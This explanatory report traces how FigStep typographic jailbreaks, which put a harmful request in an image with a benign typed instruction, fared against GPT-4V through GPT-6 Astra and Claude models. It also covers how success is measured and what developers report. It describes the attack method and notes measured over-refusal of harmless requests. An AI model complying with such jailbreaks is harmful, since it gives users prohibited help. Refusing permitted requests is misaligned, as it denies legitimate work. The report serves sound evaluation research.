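# How frontier multimodal assistants' vulnerability to FigStep-style prompts changed, 2023 to 2025

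## What a FigStep prompt is and how its success is measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from September 2023, is a well-known early example. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make the model comply anyway. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, November 2023) describes a jailbreak that puts the harmful request in an image as text, while the typed part of the prompt only asks the model to complete what the image shows. The peer-reviewed version appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in April 2025.

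Published success rates for FigStep on GPT-4V alone range from 0.07% to 34%. Much of that spread comes from how each team counted successes, so this section explains both the attack and the ways its success is measured.

### How a picture reaches the language model

An open-weight vision-language model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, roughly one per small patch. A connector, often a very small neural network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the picture and typed text as a single sequence and writes the answer. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted patches in Qwen 2.5 VL have the same status in the language model's context as word tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same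 three modules in that model's successor, with a connector that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token.

The language model has typically already had its refusal training (the post-training that teaches it to decline harmful requests), which used typed text. MiniGPT-4, one of the open models that Gong and colleagues attacked, is an extreme case because its developers trained only the connector, and nothing in that procedure teaches the model to refuse a request that arrives as image patches. Gong and colleagues proposed that the connector passes a picture's meaning to the language model without triggering the associated caution. When they plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions, the two groups formed separate clusters in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 for typed questions but overlapped for FigStep prompts. This is suggestive at best,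 since the plot reduces a very high-dimensional space to two dimensions, and a third model, CogVLM, showed no separation in any format.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) provides better evidence because it tested an intervention. It reports that an image and a text with the same meaning produce poorly matched internal states in the layers that trigger refusals, and that adding the text's internal states to the image's made the models considerably safer on toxic images. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that, across models, a wider gap between image and text representations correlated with more frequent unsafe answers.

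Some of the caution does carry over, at least in recent models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, paired harmful images with a neutral typed query in ten open models. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful pictures and from 62% to 100% for harmful requests shown as text in an image. The team traced much of the refusal behaviour to a small set of neurons that respond to harmful text, averaging 88 per model. They argued that reading the words in a picture partly reactivates these neurons. If that is right, better reading can help a model carry out a FigStep request, but it also gives the model a chance to refuse.

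### The three stages

FigStep rephrases a harmful question as the title of a list, renders that title as an image, and adds a typed instruction asking the model to fill in the list. The instruction is harmless and identical for every request, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful typed words is less likely to refuse. The list format also turns the task from answering a question into completing a document, which Gong and colleagues expected to make the model more likely to continue. Any user can carry out the attack by sending a single message with an image attached. Earlier image attacks mostly relied on computing special pixel patterns.

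FigStep belongs to a wider family called typographic jailbreaks, which includes any jailbreak that carries its harmful content as text inside an image. Prompt injection looks similar, but its image text competes with the user's instruction, for example when a web page contains hidden orders meant to divert an assistant from its user's task. In FigStep the user is the attacker, and the typed instruction and the text in the image work together. Training a model to put the user's typed instruction ahead of text in images therefore helps against injection but does very little against FigStep, because the typed instruction itself directs the model to the text in the picture.

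### Attack success rate, typed baseline and number of attempts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the model gave the prohibited answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks, and a team may have made many attempts at each request.

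The typed baseline is the success rate of the same requests when typed as plain text with no attack. It is needed to tell how much the picture contributed. A high baseline can mean that the model's safeguards are weak or that the requests are too mild to warrant refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts with baselines between 31% and 52%, and found that many, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, didn't violate the developers' rules under any reasonable reading.

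The typed baseline is also an imperfect control, because FigStep both moves the words and adds an image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to typed requests in 22 settings of 17 open models. The picture clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues reject Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the typed query. Li and colleagues' own figures give this objection some support, because one small Qwen model refused ten points more often when a blank image was present. Part of any gap between FigStep and its typed baseline may therefore come from the mere presence of a picture.

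The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Under any-of-n scoring, a request counts as a success if at least one of n attempts works, so the rate rises with more attempts. Gong and colleagues used any-of-five in their main tests. This rule suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead measures how dependable an attack is by requiring all n attempts to succeed, which lowers the rate as n increases.

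If attempts were independent and every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, any-of-n success would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

FigStep succeeded on about 60% of questions on MiniGPT-4 with a single attempt. With p = 0.6 and n = 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, but Gong and colleagues observed 90%. On their 50-question test set, that leaves five questions unanswered, where the formula predicts about half a question. The gap arises because some questions work almost every time and others fail repeatedly, so the later attempts are mostly spent on the hard ones. Ten attempts raised the rate to 98%, so four of the remaining five questions eventually worked. The rate rose far less on LLaVA-1.5, which runs with less randomness by default, from 82% with one attempt to 94% with ten.

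*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1). With parameters 1.2 and 0.8, a beta distribution reproduces the MiniGPT-4 figures for one and five attempts and gives 95% for ten, which is close to the observed 98% given how small the set is. The spread of probabilities can also reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack trailed another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

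Comparing an any-of-n rate with a single-attempt rate can therefore be very misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues typed plain harmful requests into Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, a rate that rivals those of sophisticated attacks on the same model. A typed baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack it is compared with.

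### Who decides that an answer is harmful

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same group as FigStep, reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers and found no consensus on how to judge whether an attack succeeded. The methods it identified were human annotators, lists of refusal phrases, text classifiers and general chat models.

Human judgment is the usual reference standard, and Gong and colleagues reviewed some 66,000 answers by hand. Human errors don't consistently favour one verdict, but reviewers do sometimes disagree. Two experts in *GuidedBench* (2025) agreed on 93% of 700 answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers reached a reliability score of 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but scored lower on the narrower questions of whether it legitimised the harm (0.54) and whether it enabled it (0.63). Two careful teams using different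 written criteria could easily report different success rates.

A refusal-word list counts any answer without a phrase such as "I am sorry" as a success, so it tends to over-count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages and measured a success rate of 96.0% with a word list but 2.7% with a model judge. Of 50 selected answers they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. A word list can also inflate the baseline success rate for typed questions. When Gong and colleagues typed harmful questions into CogVLM with no picture attached, it often replied that the image mentioned no such method, which is neither a refusal nor helpful to an attacker. They counted such replies as safe, but a word list could easily count them as successes.

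Safety classifiers, which companies build to flag harmful content, more often make the opposite error and miss successful jailbreaks, because these can be written in calm, technical language. Ran and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 9% and 3% of the successes in two sets of human-labelled answers. General models such as GPT-4, working from written criteria, come closest to balancing the two kinds of error. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested several judges on 300 answers against the majority vote of three experts. The last column of the table below applies those error rates to a hypothetical attack with a true success rate of 50%.

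| Judge | Harmless answers counted as successes | Successes missed | Rate reported when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word list | 64.2% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Llama Guard (safety classifier) | 9.0% | 60.9% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 2 (its successor) | 13.2% | 10.9% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 53% |

If a judge catches a share t of the true successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the average reported success rate is t × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true rate, following a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues. As a model gets safer and a approaches zero, the reported rate approaches f, so an error-prone judge can hide a real improvement. The error rates also vary by model, since a word list makes few mistakes on a model that refuses in stock phrases and many on one that rambles.

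The directions of these errors are also only tendencies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. On FigStep answers, an automated judge from the HarmBench benchmark gave a success rate 18 to 20 points below that of human reviewers, although HarmBench's judge had leaned towards over-counting in the test by Chao and colleagues. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how model judges lose accuracy when the attack or the target model differs from those used to validate them.

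Any-of-n scoring makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 10% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless answers 41% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one answer out of many.

### Refusals by the model and by the system around it

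A developer can defend against FigStep in the model, through refusal training, or in the system around it. Outside the model, an OCR check reads the text in an uploaded image and a moderation classifier scores it. An output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), the company's safety report on that model, describes defenses in both the model and the surrounding system, including an OCR check.

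An OCR check can stop FigStep without making the model behind it any less likely to comply, so a blocked attack doesn't show that the underlying weakness has gone. People who download an open-weight model can also run it without any filter. Filters can miss attacks too. The two text-only guards in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) had no image input, so they could not have blocked a request that existed only in a picture.

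The two kinds of refusal are hard to tell apart from outside. A tester with ordinary access sends a prompt and gets a reply, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes that such access does not let anyone study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. A developer's own figures may also merge the two, as OpenAI's did when it reported refusals for GPT-4V and its refusal system combined.

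Testers have some clues about whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats error messages, and identical replies to clearly different prompts, as signs of a separate moderation rule, and treats individually worded refusals as the model's own. That assumption is reasonable, but a model can also learn a stock phrase. Since Claude 4, Anthropic's streaming interface has provided firmer evidence by returning an explicit refusal code when an external classifier steps in. Google's Gemini models sometimes returned nothing in the tests for *Harm or Humor* (2026), which attributed the empty replies to content restrictions. A scorer that only checks for refusal words would count an empty reply as a successful jailbreak.

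## What OpenAI reported about requests written inside images

OpenAI released its system card for GPT-4V on 25 September 2023, about six weeks before FigStep appeared. By then, the company was already testing whether text in images could bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that jailbreaks typically use convoluted reasoning to make a model ignore its training. Once a model accepts images, a user can put part of that reasoning in a picture, such as a screenshot of written instructions. Software that searches typed prompts for known jailbreaks cannot detect text in the picture, so OpenAI concluded that it would have to rely on the vision system itself.

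### The screenshot tests of GPT-4V

OpenAI converted a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they would work better as images. The GPT-4V system card gives one example, comparing the replies of an early GPT-4V and the launch version. The result most directly relevant to FigStep is that GPT-4V and its "refusal system" together refused 100% of requests in screenshots of a "text refusal dataset", which met OpenAI's internal target.

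A text refusal dataset is presumably a set of typed requests that the model should decline. OpenAI didn't explain how the dataset relates to the collection of jailbreaks. If they are the same, the launch system withstood every jailbreak in the collection, which would be a strong result. The result is much weaker if the dataset held plain harmful requests, because a model that declines a plain request may still comply when the same request is rewritten as a jailbreak.

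OpenAI gave neither the size of the dataset nor the number of attempts per request, and both affect how much a perfect score means. Suppose each request has the same small chance p of getting past the safeguards. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops below 5% only once p exceeds roughly 3/n. A clean result on 100 screenshots is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and one on 1,000 screenshots with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Repeated attempts widen the gap. Under the any-of-five scoring of Gong and colleagues, a failure rate of 1% per attempt would become about 4.9%, if the attempts were independent.

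A screenshot of a harmful request also differs from a FigStep prompt, which includes a typed instruction to complete the text in the image. OpenAI doesn't mention such an instruction in its account of the tests, so the 100% refusal rate it reported and the 34% success rate that Gong and colleagues reported for FigStep on GPT-4V can both be accurate.

### The OCR check

OpenAI ran its OCR check on images in addition to checking the typed prompt. It said this was meant to stop pictures containing written requests, such as a plain question about how to build a bomb, from bypassing its existing safeguards for typed text.

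This is the only defense in the card that deals specifically with rendered-text requests. OpenAI didn't say what score counts as a violation or what happens when a message scores high. The system might block the message immediately, or it might only record it for later review. The second possibility is plausible because OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the card that its existing moderation classifiers inform "post-hoc enforcement" of text inputs and outputs. In that case, the user could be banned, but only after receiving the answer.

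OpenAI also did not say whether the check covered the API (the interface through which programs, including most researchers' test scripts, send prompts to the model) as well as the ChatGPT app. If it ran only in ChatGPT, an API test would measure the model without one of its main defenses. If it ran in both, a low attack success rate in an outside test might be due more to the OCR tool than to the model.

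OCR tools read large printed text easily, so how well the check would work against FigStep depends on the classifier. The text in a FigStep image is the title of an unfinished list, which may look less like a request for help than OpenAI's bomb example does. OpenAI published no detection rate for the check.

### The 97.2% figure

OpenAI's GPT-4V card reports that, after additional training, the model refused in 97.2% of its answers to requests for illicit advice. The images in that training used pictures in place of words and contained no written requests, so this second refusal rate isn't a measure of rendered text, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

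OpenAI took its existing text-only examples of illicit requests and asked GPT-4 to pick out the two most harmful short phrases in each. It then replaced each phrase with an image from the web. A picture of a knife, for example, might replace the word "kill". Human reviewers removed substitutions that didn't preserve the meaning, and OpenAI added various system messages (standing instructions that come before the user's prompt) to make the learned refusals more robust. It extended its older text-only evaluations in the same way, with up to two of these "image synonyms" per example.

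OpenAI aimed to train the model to refuse prompts in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but harmful together. With these image synonyms, the model has to work out that a knife means killing. In FigStep, the image alone spells out the harmful subject, so the model has to treat words in a picture as cautiously as typed words. Training on one may well help with the other, but OpenAI reported no test of that. The 97.2% is also not a success rate for the OCR check, which works on written text and would find none in a photograph of a knife.

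The same training changed how GPT-4V phrased its refusals. OpenAI counted only concise refusals as correct in style, and the rate of correct style on requests for illicit advice rose from 44.4% to 72.2%. More uniform refusals should make it somewhat easier for outside testers to detect GPT-4V's refusals accurately with lists of common refusal words.

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) introduced a model that processes text, images, audio and video with a single neural network. The card focuses on voice. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it had also evaluated text and vision and found no incremental risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. FigStep had been public for nine months when the card was published. The footnote may mean that OpenAI considered the risk of text rendered in images already covered, since the GPT-4V card discusses it, but it doesn't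 show how GPT-4o performed.

For speech, OpenAI did publish the kind of comparison that would be useful for images. It converted its existing typed safety tests into audio and scored the model's answers to both versions. GPT-4o answered 95% of typed requests and 93% of spoken ones safely, and OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well from text to audio. It also ran a moderation classifier on transcripts of the audio, which is the spoken counterpart of the OCR check. A matching test for images would render the typed requests as pictures and report both safety rates.

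OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, included a score for GPT-4o's handling of images. OpenAI (2024) gave both models disallowed requests that combined text and an image, and used an automated grader to check whether the answers broke the company's rules. This metric, "not_unsafe", differs from the refusal rate in the GPT-4V card because it counts any reply with nothing harmful in it as safe, including evasive or useless replies that aren't refusals.

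| Test with image and text | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, exploitative | 100% safe | 96.9% safe |
| Self-harm, instructions | 99.2% safe | 95.1% safe |
| Self-harm, intent | 98.6% safe | 97.2% safe |
| All disallowed requests | 99.1% safe | 96.1% safe |
| Harmless requests | 48% answered | 96% answered |

The newer model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the disallowed requests, up from 0.9% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also refused about half of the harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on safety, so GPT-4o's high score is weak evidence that it could recognize harmful content in a picture. On OpenAI's standard typed test, GPT-4o answered 91% of harmless requests. The two tests contain different requests, but a gap this wide suggests that GPT-4o was much more likely to refuse harmless requests when a picture was attached, as Zhang and colleagues later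 found for several open models.

The breakdown covers only sexual content and self-harm, not illegal activity, and OpenAI didn't say whether any of the images contained written requests. OpenAI also reported four jailbreak evaluations in the o1 card, including one that applies publicly known jailbreaks to its standard harmful requests, but didn't mention images when describing them.

In one test in the card, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, let participants in its jailbreaking arena attack o1 with pictures as well as text. OpenAI reported that 5% of the harmful image-and-text submissions succeeded against o1, compared with about 4% against GPT-4o. For text alone the rates were 6% and about 3.5%, so pictures gave attackers no clear advantage. After reviewing the data, OpenAI attributed o1's higher rates to the longer, more detailed answers it gave once someone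 had got past its refusals.

These rates are hard to compare with FigStep's. They are shares of all submitted attempts, including failed ones by people still learning what works, whereas FigStep's rate is a share of requests. In addition, an attempt involving violence or self-harm counted as a success only if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the answer at 0.8 or higher. That classifier tends to miss successful jailbreaks, so the arena's figures are more likely too low than too high. OpenAI also didn't separate pictures containing written requests from other pictures.

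### o3 and o4-mini

The next reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, can crop and transform images while they reason. In their April 2025 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported image-and-text scores in the same three categories as before. The new models answered 99% to 100% of requests safely, compared with 95% to 97% for o1. This time OpenAI did not report how often the models answered harmless requests with images. Of the harmless typed requests, o3 answered 84% and o1 answered 86%, so o3 was slightly more cautious in general. It is unclear how much of the gain on images came from extra caution.

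OpenAI also asked outside testers to attack four models at once through an interface that hid the models' names. The testers held conversations that included images, kept those in which at least one model gave an answer they considered unsafe, and picked the least safe reply in each. OpenAI used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The testers generally considered o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all three reasoning models safer than GPT-4o.

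That last result reverses the ranking from December, when GPT-4o outscored o1 on disallowed image requests. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measured different things. The December test used a fixed set of requests, on which a very cautious model does well. The human testers searched for prompts that worked, and GPT-4o's caution seems to have been easier to get around than o1's. FigStep also tries to get around a model's caution, so the human testing is closer to it, though OpenAI again gave no separate result for text in images.

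Reasoning could plausibly help models resist FigStep. OpenAI trains o1 and o3 to reason through its safety policies before answering, and a model that copies the words from an image into its reasoning has in effect turned the request back into typed text. The image-refusal results for both models are consistent with this but don't test it.

### Six categories of image request, from July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI replaced its image tests with a new set that has six categories. The set was introduced in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. Two of the categories, illicit behaviour and attack planning, are much closer than the earlier ones to the instructions for harmful acts that FigStep prompts are designed to elicit. As before, the inputs are disallowed combinations of text and image, and the score is the share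 of answers that a grading model classifies as safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported new results from the same tests and included GPT-5 for comparison. "Thinking" models reason at length before answering, while "Instant" models usually reply faster.

| Safe answers to image-and-text requests | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Instant |
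|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 93.1% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Attack planning | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Erotic content | 98.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Most of the later scores are higher than o3's. The share of unsafe answers about illicit behaviour fell from 2.9% for o3 to 0.6% for GPT-5 Thinking, then rose to 2.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI said the new models were generally on par with their predecessors, except that GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse on self-harm, which OpenAI was working to fix.

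Many of these differences are too small to interpret, because OpenAI's scores for a single model changed by similar amounts between reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave image scores on 27 October for the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. The GPT-5.1 addendum gave scores for both versions again on 12 November.

| Safe answers, GPT-5 Instant | August version, reported in October | August version, reported in November | October version, reported in October | October version, reported in November |
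|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Illicit behaviour | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Attack planning | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Erotic content | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

According to the October report, the update made GPT-5 Instant slightly less safe on illicit requests, but according to the November report, it eliminated unsafe answers to them. The October version's self-harm score also fell by 1.9 points between the two reports. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little, although GPT-5.1 Thinking's four-point decline on self-harm is probably real. With scores this close to 100%, errors by the grading model could also account for much of the remaining gap.

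Scores this close to 100% also reflect how easy the requests are. OpenAI had already decided that its older typed test was too easy to measure further progress, and had built a harder one from real conversations that its models handled badly. The August version of GPT-5 Instant gave safe answers to about 70% of the non-violent illicit requests in the harder typed test, but to about 99% of the illicit requests with images. Because the typed requests were chosen for their difficulty, this gap doesn't show that the model handles images more safely than text. A comparably hard set of image requests might produce much lower scores.

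OpenAI also describes the image tests as disallowed requests and doesn't mention jailbreaks. A model that refuses a disallowed request may still comply when a jailbreak is used. In the October report, the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored between 92.6% and 96.7% on the four categories of a test called StrongReject. In the November report, the same version gave safe answers to only 68.3% of the prompts in a jailbreak test adapted from the academic benchmark of that name. OpenAI didn't explain the drop, but the prompts or the grading are much more likely to have changed than the model version, which dates from August.

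### The 2026 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reuses the image tests from the ChatGPT agent card, but now calls the metric the "safe completion" rate. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The card still groups the results under general image-and-text requests and gives no separate figure for rendered text.

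OpenAI was clearer in its 2026 cards about which safeguards were on. It said it evaluated GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards, and it said the same of GPT-6 Astra's safety benchmarks. OpenAI measured GPT-4V's 100% refusal rate with the refusal system on, so comparing that figure with a later score of 98% or 99% would suggest a decline that may never have happened. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable.

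OpenAI has made its jailbreak tests much harder, but its description of the tests for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention images. It used attacks written by AI models that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, and half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. The fixed prompts cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. A second test lets an attacker adapt over several turns and counts the defense as successful only if it holds in all n attempts, which is the complement of any-of-n attack success. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test.

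OpenAI publishes more detail on prompt injection through web pages. In the ChatGPT agent card, it reported that the model ignored irrelevant instructions 99.5% of the time in a text-based browser and 95% of the time in a visual browser. The scenarios differed, so the gap isn't purely an effect of vision. For Astra, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Neither result applies to FigStep, where the user is the attacker.

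OpenAI now collects its safety reports on its Deployment Safety Hub. In late 2026, the recent updates listed on its *Deployment safety* page included cards for new models, a cybersecurity version of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no report devoted to jailbreaks through images.

OpenAI is not known to have responded publicly to the FigStep disclosure, and its image-safety results from o1 to GPT-6 Astra don't mention the attack. Whether OpenAI added a defense specifically against FigStep can only be inferred from outside tests such as *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen et al., 2024), which found GPT-4V more robust to jailbreaks than open-source models.

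## What Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers reported

When OpenAI launched GPT-4V, it published the model's refusal rate for harmful requests presented as screenshots of text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba are not known to have published an equivalent figure for their own models. They reported other safety results, of which Anthropic's test of Claude 3 comes closest to showing how a model handles harmful images.

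### Claude 3 and its 378 image prompts

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, four months after FigStep appeared. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a red-teaming exercise in which testers tried to get harmful answers with prompts that combined images and text. The testers held multi-turn conversations with two of the models, Opus and Sonnet, on topics such as fraud, dangerous weapons, violent extremism and illegal substances.

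Anthropic marked each answer pass or fail on two criteria. The first was harmlessness, which meant following the company's usage policy and other rules. The second was whether the model had correctly identified what the prompt showed and given a thorough, informative reply. Opus answered harmlessly on 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%) and Sonnet on 375 (99.2%). Anthropic didn't say whether people or a model judged the answers.

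The rates are imprecise because there were so few failures. If the prompts were independent, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be between about 1% and 4% for Opus, and between about 0.3% and 2.3% for Sonnet. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't establish that Sonnet was safer than the larger Opus.

Both figures are general image-safety scores. Anthropic didn't list rendered text among its topics or say how many of the images contained written requests. Claude 3 could read such images, since in another example in the card Opus transcribes hard-to-read handwriting from a low-quality photo.

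Anthropic reported a weakness in its Claude 3 models that resembles the one FigStep exploits. The models sometimes failed to detect or acknowledge that an image was harmful, especially when the accompanying text looked innocent, as it does in a FigStep prompt. But Anthropic classed these answers as harmless though undesirable, so they show Claude 3 overlooking harm in images without giving prohibited answers. The company said it was using the cases to improve its models.

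It is also unclear how much of the result was due to the model itself. Anthropic ran classifiers on users' prompts. When one flagged a prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to respond more cautiously or, in severe cases, blocked the answer. Anthropic didn't say whether these classifiers could read text in an image, as OpenAI's OCR check does, or whether they were running during the red-teaming.

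### Claude 3.5 and the move away from counting refusals

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, contains no image-safety result. It does show that the new model read documents in images better than Claude 3 Opus, scoring 95.2% against 89.3% on a standard benchmark. In the refusal tests, which used typed prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 96.4% of the toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and wrongly refused 11.0% of the non-toxic ones.

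In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said its safety teams had carried out "rigorous multimodal red-team exercises". It did not say how many prompts they used or report image results separately. Its testers covered 14 policy areas in six languages and found overall harm rates similar to or slightly lower than the earlier model's.

On WildChat, however, the upgraded model's refusals of toxic messages fell from 96.4% to 89.2%, and its wrongful refusals fell from 11.0% to 5.3%. A model can refuse less often and still cause slightly less harm, because it can reply to a toxic message without providing anything harmful.

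Anthropic built this distinction into its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. One classifier flagged refusals, and another flagged answers that broke the company's response policies. Anthropic also had a different model write several answers that were as helpful as possible. If at least one was helpful without breaking the policies, refusing that prompt counted as unnecessary.

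### What a relative score can show

The main result in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* is that unnecessary refusals fell by 45% compared with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the model answered without extended reasoning. This is a relative score. If the old rate is a and the relative reduction is r, the new rate is

a × (1 − r)

A 45% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 22%, or from 2% to 1.1%. It shows that the rate fell on one set of prompts, but the reader needs the old rate to work out the new one.

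Anthropic also published the absolute rates, which provide information missing from the 45% figure. The prompts were a mix of harmful and borderline requests that Anthropic had kept separate from its training data.

| Type of answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, no policy violation | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
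| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Policy violations tripled, but only from 0.2% to 0.6%. A developer that published just the relative change could make the same result sound alarming by reporting a 200% increase in violations, or reassuring by reporting the drop in unnecessary refusals.

A FigStep success rate is an absolute share of requests, so it can't be compared with a relative score. Even the 0.6% is a poor comparison, because many of Anthropic's prompts had a safe and helpful answer, whereas a FigStep test uses requests that the model is supposed to decline. Anthropic's description of the grading method also doesn't mention images.

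Another part of the card describes a prompt-injection test with 176 tasks. Some included on-screen text with instructions to download potentially malicious content unrelated to the user's request. The model resisted 74% of the attacks without extra safeguards, and Anthropic raised this to 88% with further training and classifiers. Like OpenAI's injection results, these figures provide little evidence about vulnerability to FigStep.

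### Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic reported a much larger test in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It gave each model tens of thousands of prompts, in several languages, that clearly violated its usage policy. An automatic grader judged 98.43% of Opus 4's answers harmless, and 98.99% of Sonnet 4's. The examples Anthropic gives are typed questions, and it doesn't mention images in its account of the test.

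These scores suggest that recent Claude models give harmful answers to 2% or fewer of plain typed requests. They are useful mainly as a baseline for outside tests of FigStep, and only a rough one, because those tests use different requests and judges.

Anthropic also ran an adapted version of the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark. A Claude model without safety training rewrote harmful requests using various jailbreak techniques, and a request counted as a success if at least one technique worked (any-of-n scoring). Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 failed on 18.21% of these requests but gave harmful answers to only about 2% of plain harmful requests. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives an attacker several chances to succeed on each request.

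Extended reasoning cut the success rate from 18.21% to 2.24% for Opus 4, from 6.71% to 2.24% for Sonnet 4, and from 31.95% to 10.22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had found that harmful final answers were about equally likely with and without reasoning. The two tests used different prompts and attacks, so the benefit may depend on the kind of attack. Anthropic's description of the StrongREJECT test didn't name individual techniques or say whether any used images, so these results don't show whether reasoning helps Claude resist FigStep.

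Anthropic repeated the test of plain requests for each new model and rescored some older models each time. It published a *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, one for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in October, and one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

| Harmless answers to prohibited requests | May 2025, several languages | September and October 2025, English | November 2025, six languages |
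|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% | 97.27% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.99% | 98.22% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 98.76% | 99.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 99.29% | 98.87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 99.38% | 99.31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 99.78% |

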